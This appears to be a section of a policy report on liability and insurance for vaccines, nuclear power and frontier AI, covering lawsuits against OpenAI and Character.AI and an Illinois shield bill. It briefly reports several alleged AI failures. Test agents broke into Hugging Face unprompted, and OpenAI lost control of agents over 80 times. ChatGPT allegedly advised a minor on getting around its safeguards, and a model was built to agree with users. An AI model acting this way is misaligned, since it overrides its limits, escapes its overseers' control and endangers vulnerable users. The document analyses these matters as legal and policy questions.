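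### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary in 2025, wants to change the programme. By January 2026 he had removed at least four of the nine members of the programme's advisory commission, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026). In March the lawyer Aaron Siri petitioned the health department about the programme, according to a National Press Foundation timeline (2026).

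In January, the CDC also stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal judge put the new schedule on hold in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that a vaccine normally joins the Table after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children, and that both the liability shield and the right to compensation depend on the Table. Kennedy has claimed that doctors who depart from the CDC's recommendations lose their protection, but by May his department had not changed the Table.

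In October, the US health department (HHS, 2026) announced a wider effort to investigate vaccine injuries. The effort includes a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

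The health secretary can add injuries to the Table or delete them through a formal rulemaking. Adding injuries would help more petitioners win, and the fund would pay them rather than the manufacturers. Removing a whole vaccine would have a much larger effect, and the Act does not explicitly allow it. People injured by that vaccine would lose access to the fund, and its maker would again face the kind of lawsuits that drove companies out of the market in the 1980s.

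## Nuclear power: capped liability and compulsory insurance

Three decades before Congress shielded vaccine makers, who were leaving their market, it shielded the nuclear industry because electricity companies were refusing to enter theirs. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have, and one such accident could ruin both the operator and its suppliers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry can owe the public, but victims can still sue, and operators have to buy insurance.

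The original cap was $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the federal government promised the other $500 million. Reactor builders and electricity companies told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The companies stood to benefit from a cap, but few had been willing to build before the Act.

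### How the Act works

An operator needs insurance to hold a licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, a large plant must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. That is currently $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all these policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million.

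If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors have to contribute, no matter whose reactor failed. They owe up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million per reactor. Operators pay only after an accident, so no fund holds this money. Congress added this second layer in 1975. As companies built more reactors, the operators' contributions replaced the government's $500 million promise, which ended for large reactors in 1982.

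The insurance, the contributions and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on liability. If the harm exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full. The Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress could tax the nuclear industry, use general tax revenue or fail to agree on a plan.

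The Act also channels claims to the operator, whose cover pays for the liability of everyone involved, including the companies that designed and built the reactor. Suppliers therefore don't need separate insurance against the same accident, and insurers can offer more cover for each plant. But a supplier whose design is dangerous pays nothing towards the public's losses. Victims cannot claim on their own insurance, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

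Since 1966, operators have also had to give up most of their legal defences if the NRC declares a serious release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Claimants then have to prove how much they lost and that the radioactive material caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. The operator can still argue that a claimant failed to limit the damage.

The cover extends to theft and sabotage. Fertiliser makers escaped liability because judges treated the bombers' crimes as a superseding cause. That argument would be much harder for a reactor operator to use after a serious release, because the operator could no longer defend itself by showing that it was not at fault.

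In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to 31 December 2065. This deadline applies only to new reactors, because existing ones keep their protection for as long as they operate (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

### Who pays after a $50 billion accident

Suppose a single reactor causes $50 billion of damage to the public. This is a severe case, but in risk studies submitted for licence renewals, operators estimated that the worst accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant.

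| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Industry contributions | Operators, $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | 30% |
| Surcharge | The same operators, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | 1.5% |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $33.7 billion | 67.5% |

A company that owned only the failed reactor would owe $165.9 million, a third of 1% of the harm. A company that owned one well-run reactor elsewhere would owe the same amount. The pool gives victims far more than most operators could pay alone, but it does little to make careless operators pay more than careful ones. In that respect it resembles the flat tax on vaccines.

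The money could also arrive slowly. Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the $15 billion would take more than six years to collect. If Congress approves, the NRC can borrow from the Treasury to pay victims sooner, and the operators repay the loan with interest. A federal court must approve a distribution plan before payments pass 15% of the cap, partly so that some money remains for people whose illnesses appear years later.

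An accident at several reactors would raise the cap. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because each release would trigger its own round of contributions. Every American operator would then owe about $500 million for each reactor it runs.

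### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The Act's only major test came on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they didn't spend. Insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

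The total came to about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. Insurers paid all of it from the first layer. No American accident has required contributions from other operators, so the part of the system meant for disasters remains untested.

The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's owner much more than it cost the public. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. The Price-Anderson Act neither covers nor caps this kind of loss. An operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it expects to pay the public very little. Gun and fertiliser makers have no comparable reason to prevent misuse, because a shooting or a bombing does not destroy their factories.

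After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their sites, now for at least $1.06 billion. Operators buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers).

### How much the cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the full cost of an accident. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, by Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation in a published comment and reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million.

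Any such estimate depends on the assumed frequency of a kind of accident that has never happened in the United States. A 1975 government study expected serious damage to a reactor's core once in 20,000 years of operation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that a later study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers were assuming about once in 400 years. If one core accident in 50 becomes the $50 billion disaster described above, the expected damage beyond the cap, at $33.7 billion per disaster, is $34,000 per reactor per year using the government's figure and $1.7 million using the insurers'.

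Even a precise estimate would show only how much cheaper the cap makes nuclear power, not how it affects safety. The lower cost mainly affects how many reactors companies build. The cap removes an operator's liability only for harm above $16.3 billion, and most operators would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Abolishing the cap alone would do little for safety because these operators would still be judgment-proof.

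The protection is more generous for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer, and their liability cap is still the $560 million that Congress set in 1957. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. The government would pay for any damage between that amount and the cap.

### Did insurers and other operators make reactors safer?

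Insurers and all the other operators lose money if a nuclear plant has an accident, and supporters of the system argue that this gives them a reason to watch each operator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on research by Gudgel and Rees to describe how they do so. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that also inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one company ignored its warnings, INPO showed them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives.

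Insurers also charge more for plants that do badly in inspections. Their ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports and with INPO's private safety index, so insurers seem to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones. A 1992 review of incidents found that the insurers' estimate of one core accident in 400 years was more accurate than the government's. But premiums cover expenses, profit and an extra charge for uncertainty as well as expected losses, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed.

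Premiums put little financial pressure on operators. Doubling the average premium for a single-reactor site would cost its operator another $1.1 million a year, which is trivial compared with a $973 million cleanup. Insurers' real power is their ability to refuse cover. This power depends on federal licensing, because a plant without financial protection cannot keep its licence.

The shared second layer puts little pressure on operators either. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors combined. Even if every such accident used up the whole second layer, an operator would expect to pay only about $0.8 million per reactor per year. Operators probably had a better reason to watch each other, because another bad accident could turn the public and the NRC against every reactor in the country.

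The effects of private monitoring are hard to separate from those of the NRC, which licenses reactors, writes the safety rules and does its own inspections. Every large American reactor is subject to the NRC, the insurers and INPO at once, so researchers cannot compare them with reactors that have private monitoring but no federal regulator. The insurers' ratings agree with the NRC's reports, but this could be because insurers found the same problems independently or because they read the reports. INPO's removal of the two executives also relied partly on the NRC. The record shows that insurers and operators took monitoring seriously, but not how many accidents they prevented or whether they would have done as well without the NRC.

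### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or chemical weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure.

The developer alone would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a cap, so victims could not sue a business that had merely deployed the model. Trout thinks the developer is usually best placed to prevent the harm, especially as models become more autonomous. Making one company liable would also reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on covering that company.

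He gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. Even a developer that could not pay the damages from a catastrophe would pay something towards them each year through its premium. The developers that grow fastest may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate. If every developer has to buy cover, the safest ones cannot drop out and leave insurers with only the riskiest customers.

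Trout also expects AI insurers to behave like nuclear insurers. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use for free. But no insurer could cover an AI catastrophe alone, so insurers would have to form a pool. The pool would keep the benefit of any research it funded, and it would also have a reason to inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules.

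He defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. If the cap is well above those assets and the developer has to insure up to it, more money is at stake than the assets alone. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

This is a good answer to the objection that any cap must weaken deterrence. But the extra money improves deterrence only if insurers can identify careful developers and charge them less.

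### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had little data either and relied on models of how a reactor could fail. But reactors are easier to model than AI systems because each stays in one place and keeps much the same design for decades. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

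The pool would also be much smaller. If five frontier developers each contributed $165.9 million after a disaster, they would raise about $830 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. The developers' risks may also be more closely linked than those of reactors. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that many products share the same underlying model, so one flaw can cause harm in many places at once.

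*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual like NEIL. This could give them a reason to share safety knowledge, as nuclear operators do. But NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants. American Nuclear Insurers and the shared second layer pay for harm to the public, so they are a closer model for AI catastrophes.

AI also has no equivalent of the NRC. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a developer that lost its insurance would not lose a licence. And no agency has the authority and expertise to declare a Critical AI Occurrence. That decision would often be harder than in nuclear power, where inspectors can measure a release of radiation. If a terrorist used a chatbot while making a pathogen, experts might disagree for years about how much the chatbot had helped. Trout thinks insurance might work better than public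 agencies currently can, though he does not present it as a full substitute for regulation. The nuclear record cannot confirm that insurance would work better, because nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a federal regulator.

The most serious difficulty is how large the harm could be. Trout's $200 billion is more than 12 times the cap for an accident at one American reactor, and an engineered pandemic could cost far more. After almost 70 years of experience, private insurers offer only $500 million per nuclear site, about a quarter less after inflation than the $60 million they offered in 1957. Most of the money for an AI catastrophe would therefore have to come from developers or taxpayers.

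Trout accepts that some risks are uninsurable and suggests that the government could cover them. Tran objects that the public would then bear the losses while developers kept the profits, and doubts that commercial AI is enough of a public good to justify government coverage.

The government could reduce this problem by charging developers according to their risk, but it did not do so for reactors. The Price-Anderson Act sets the standard fee for federal cover at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output. At that rate, a careful operator and a careless one would each pay $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover on a typical large reactor, which produces 3 million kilowatts of heat.

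## Lawsuits against AI developers over what users did

Congress has not given AI developers their own liability shield, such as the cap it gave reactor operators. When someone sues over harm involving a chatbot, judges apply ordinary tort law and may also have to apply a 1996 statute that protects websites. Most of the prominent suits are against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Raine v. OpenAI

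Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In their design claim, they accuse OpenAI of building GPT-4o, the model he used, to keep people talking. It remembered personal details, sounded like a sympathetic friend and tended to agree with him. They argue that a safer design was available, because OpenAI's software had already flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm and could have ended the conversations or alerted someone. In their negligence claim, they say the company cut safety testing short to release the model ahead of a Google product and failed to warn parents of the danger.

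In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid users to ask for help harming themselves or to get around safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230, the 1996 statute, as well.

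Purdue blamed its customers in much the same way, but California law makes that defence harder. A manufacturer there escapes liability for misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company will struggle to say that it never expected a use that it forbids in its terms and trains its model to respond to. The terms are also a weak defence when the user is a child, since minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI has a better argument about causation, because courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause and Adam's parents must show that a different design would have saved him.

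Many similar suits in California's state courts now form one coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). By early December 2026, there was no public report of a verdict or settlement in the Raines' case.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

In 1995 a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that ignored what its users posted would have faced less legal risk. Congress removed this disincentive to moderate the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Courts often dismiss cases under Section 230 before discovery, and they have applied it even when the company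 knew about the harmful post.

But the shield covers only other people's content. A company loses it for any material it is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing, and OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. The law's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not protect such text, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

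OpenAI can reply that a model is trained on other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other websites, so this argument may work when a chatbot closely repeats a web page. The argument is much weaker when the chatbot gives personal advice that appears nowhere else. No appeals court appears to have settled the issue.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes how lawyers did this in a suit against Meta and YouTube, arguing that the companies had negligently built features that addicted young users. In March 2026 a California jury found both companies liable.

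A claim that a company failed to warn someone may also avoid the shield. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue the owner of a modelling website. She alleged that the owner knew two men were using the site to find rape victims but did not warn its users. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because she was not blaming the owner for anything others had posted.

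### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability for a design defect applies to products, and software companies usually argue that they provide a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of that argument for chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after long romantic conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker and Google that October. Futurism reported that they asked for dismissal mainly by arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

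In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia could therefore sue over the app passing itself off as a real person, but not merely because one of its characters had expressed a harmful idea.

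The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. A car's steering column is separate from its advertisements, but most of what a chatbot does is write text. If a developer trains a model to agree with its users, an agreeable reply to a suicidal teenager is both expression and the result of a design decision.

Conway also accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the app's maker (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). On that reasoning, a developer whose model runs inside another company's app may have to defend the model's design. Nuclear law, by contrast, makes the operator's insurance cover its suppliers.

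Conway had ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope or let their lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither has happened. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

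### The Tumbler Ridge school shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI can't accuse these victims of misusing ChatGPT or breaking its terms, as it accused Adam Raine, but it can still argue that the killer's crime was a superseding cause.

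In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to the complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). A safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation and only closed the account. Van Rootselaar then opened another account.

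OpenAI accepts that it banned her without alerting the police. It said after the shooting that her messages had not met its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry". The plaintiffs say the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, and that OpenAI put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

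Seven relatives and victims sued in California in April, and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The September group included teachers, students and a principal who were at the school. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The province sued too, on 21 September. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is also that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police.

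### Did OpenAI have to tell the police?

American law does not usually require a company to warn anyone about a crime someone else might commit. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court ruled that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need a court to recognise a similar duty for a chatbot company.

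The plaintiffs' facts are stronger than those in the fertiliser cases. ICI Explosives knew only that some terrorist might misuse its product. OpenAI had a warning about a particular user, much as the Port Authority had a report about its own garage before the 1993 bombing. OpenAI could also refuse to serve her, as an airline can refuse a passenger, although its ban failed.

A therapist may have a few dozen patients, but ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). If one user in a million wrote something that looked like a plan for violence, staff would have to judge 700 cases every week. Many of those users would be writing fiction or venting anger, and a police visit could harm them. The plaintiffs must also show that, if OpenAI had reported the user in June 2025,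 the police would have acted in a way that prevented the shooting the following February.

A duty that depends on what a company knows could also discourage it from looking for dangerous use. OpenAI faces these claims partly because its software searched for dangerous conversations and its staff read them. A developer that never checked would have had no such warning, just as an online service in 1995 was legally safer if it did not moderate. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have discovered. That test would still not cover developers that publish their models' weights, since they cannot see what people do with the copies.

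### OpenAI's motions and the chat records

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where a court could more easily compel evidence. It also said that the shooting raises local issues about policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That list suggests a further defence, that other institutions also had chances to stop the attack.

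OpenAI argued that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's. British Columbia weakened that argument within days by suing in California itself. The plaintiffs can also point out that OpenAI is headquartered in California.

Moving the cases to Canada would probably reduce what OpenAI can expect to pay considerably. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000. British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly compensates families for lost financial support, so awards for the death of a child are usually small. An American judge who kept the cases might still apply some of that law. There was no public ruling on the motions by early December.

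On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, including the passages about explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had asked her to keep all the records secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on stored electronic communications. Corley replied that the police had not asked for secrecy and that British Columbia opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law covered ChatGPT.

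The records could support a claim about ChatGPT's design, in addition to the argument about the police. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue". *Mother Jones* magazine, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards. Under PLCAA, a similar suit against a gun maker would probably have ended before anyone saw such evidence. Here, the judge ordered the records released before any public ruling on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

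### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The authorities say that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when and where to find crowds on campus. He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT should have had a way to tell someone that the police might need to investigate (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

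OpenAI's position is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases because there is no public evidence that its staff knew about Ikner. The company says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) agrees and adds that the questions did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. The whole series might still have alarmed a careful reader, even if each question looked innocent alone. A jury might therefore have to decide whether a reasonable design would have included a check for patterns across conversations.

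In September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has since told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The court had not publicly ruled on OpenAI's request by early December.

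The argument that the information was public is about causation. If a search engine would have given Ikner the same answers, a refusal from ChatGPT might have changed nothing. The argument would be much weaker if a model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon, using information he could not have found or understood alone.

### The states' suits

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in June. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI deceptively promoted its products as safe, particularly for children, when they were harmful.

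These states rely on consumer-protection law, the kind of law that allowed the Sandy Hook families to sue despite PLCAA. A consumer-protection claim focuses on what the company told the public, so a state may not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. OpenAI also cannot accuse a state of misusing ChatGPT, just as tobacco companies could not blame the states for smoking.

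But deception claims could lead developers to say less about their safeguards, because a company that makes no promises about safety is harder to sue for deception. Laws that require developers to publish safety policies would limit that effect.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. No customer had asked these agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI had not released the models they ran on.

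California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

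Most of the defences in the other cases would do little for OpenAI here. It has no user to blame for misuse or for breaking its terms. Section 230 is unlikely to help, since nobody else provided the harmful content. A court would also find it hard to treat the agents' actions as a superseding cause, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the test conditions. The case resembles an accident at a company's own factory more than the misuse of a product it sold.

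In its defense, OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Following industry custom can help a defendant, but a court can also find a whole industry careless. OpenAI may have a stronger argument against the nuisance claim, because a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people and the July attack had one main corporate victim. California responds that further escapes could threaten anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state's courts have been fairly open to such claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

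California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order to change practices could require specific safeguards, whereas damages only give a company a reason to choose its own. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. In discovery, a judge could compel the company to hand over more, which could reveal more of what happened.

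### What developers changed after being sued

AI developers have changed their products much sooner after lawsuits than most of the older industries did, but they were usually under other pressure as well.

| Date | Change | Earlier lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced new safety measures for minors | *Garcia*, the same month | Press coverage |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | *Raine*, in August | Two state attorneys general and a federal inquiry |
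| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 | *Garcia* and similar suits | Federal inquiry and bills in Congress |
| February 2026 | OpenAI loosened its test for telling the police about a user | None yet over Tumbler Ridge | The Canadian government |
| May 2026 | OpenAI let adults choose a trusted contact for it to alert in a crisis | *Raine* and similar suits | Continuing public concern about self-harm |

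OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that a suit had an effect. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued and introduced them about a month later. In between, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to its board about children's safety. Both were also reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure, so it had a strong reason to satisfy them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

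The lawsuit and the official pressure were connected. According to Insurance Journal, Bonta said OpenAI had to make sure that what happened to Adam Raine did not happen again. Much of what the public knew about Adam's conversations came from his parents' complaint. This fits Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that regulators often learn about a danger from a lawsuit. The suit probably led OpenAI to add the controls sooner, although the company might have added them eventually anyway.

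Publicity probably mattered more than the prospect of damages. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to Martin. If each of the 37 private Tumbler Ridge claims cost it $50 million, the total of $1.85 billion would be about 0.2% of that value. A company of that size can pay damages for a mass shooting on this scale, but the payments alone might not change its priorities.

The lawsuits are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's new rule on reporting users to the police. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation soon after the shooting, and before the end of February OpenAI told them that its staff could now report a user who had not named a target, a method or a time. The California suits did not begin until April. OpenAI may have expected them, but the government's demands explain the timing better. The suits could still make the change last. OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary policy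 at any time, but a ruling that it should have reported Van Rootselaar would put pressure on every developer that reviews its users' conversations.

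## Bills that would shield AI developers or make them easier to sue

Courts have not yet settled how far AI developers are liable for what their users do, and legislators may decide first. In 2025 and 2026, legislators proposed several bills that would shield developers and at least as many that would make them easier to sue. None of the shield bills has become law, and most of the others are still drafts.

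### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. The bill would shield developers that have published two safety documents from liability for "critical harms", unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computational operations or $100 million of computing to train, which would probably include those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

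A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, described the shield as covering any harm on that scale, but the bill also limits how the harm comes about. Either someone must create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model must do something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

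The bill would have shielded a careless developer if a terrorist used its chatbot to make a pathogen that killed thousands. It would not have shielded the developer if he used the chatbot to build a fertiliser bomb as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City, because the bomb is not one of the listed weapons and a human ran the plot. The shield would have applied to a billion-dollar cyberattack if AI agents carried it out alone, but not if a criminal directed them. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell far below the bill's threshold for harm. The bill would have removed liability for negligence in two of the most feared AI disasters, engineered weapons and agents out of control, and left it in place almost everywhere else.

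This protection would have required little of developers. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it. The protocol had to describe the company's testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, and how it would monitor the model in use. At release, the developer also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

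The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the company used outside testers, so a company that used none could comply by saying so. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that promised to watch for misuse but stopped after release would apparently have kept its immunity.

Developers could avoid even these conditions. A developer could skip both documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or risks, from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the agency did not find them safe. Complying with a similar law in another state also counted, so a company already publishing a safety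 framework in California might have had little more to do.

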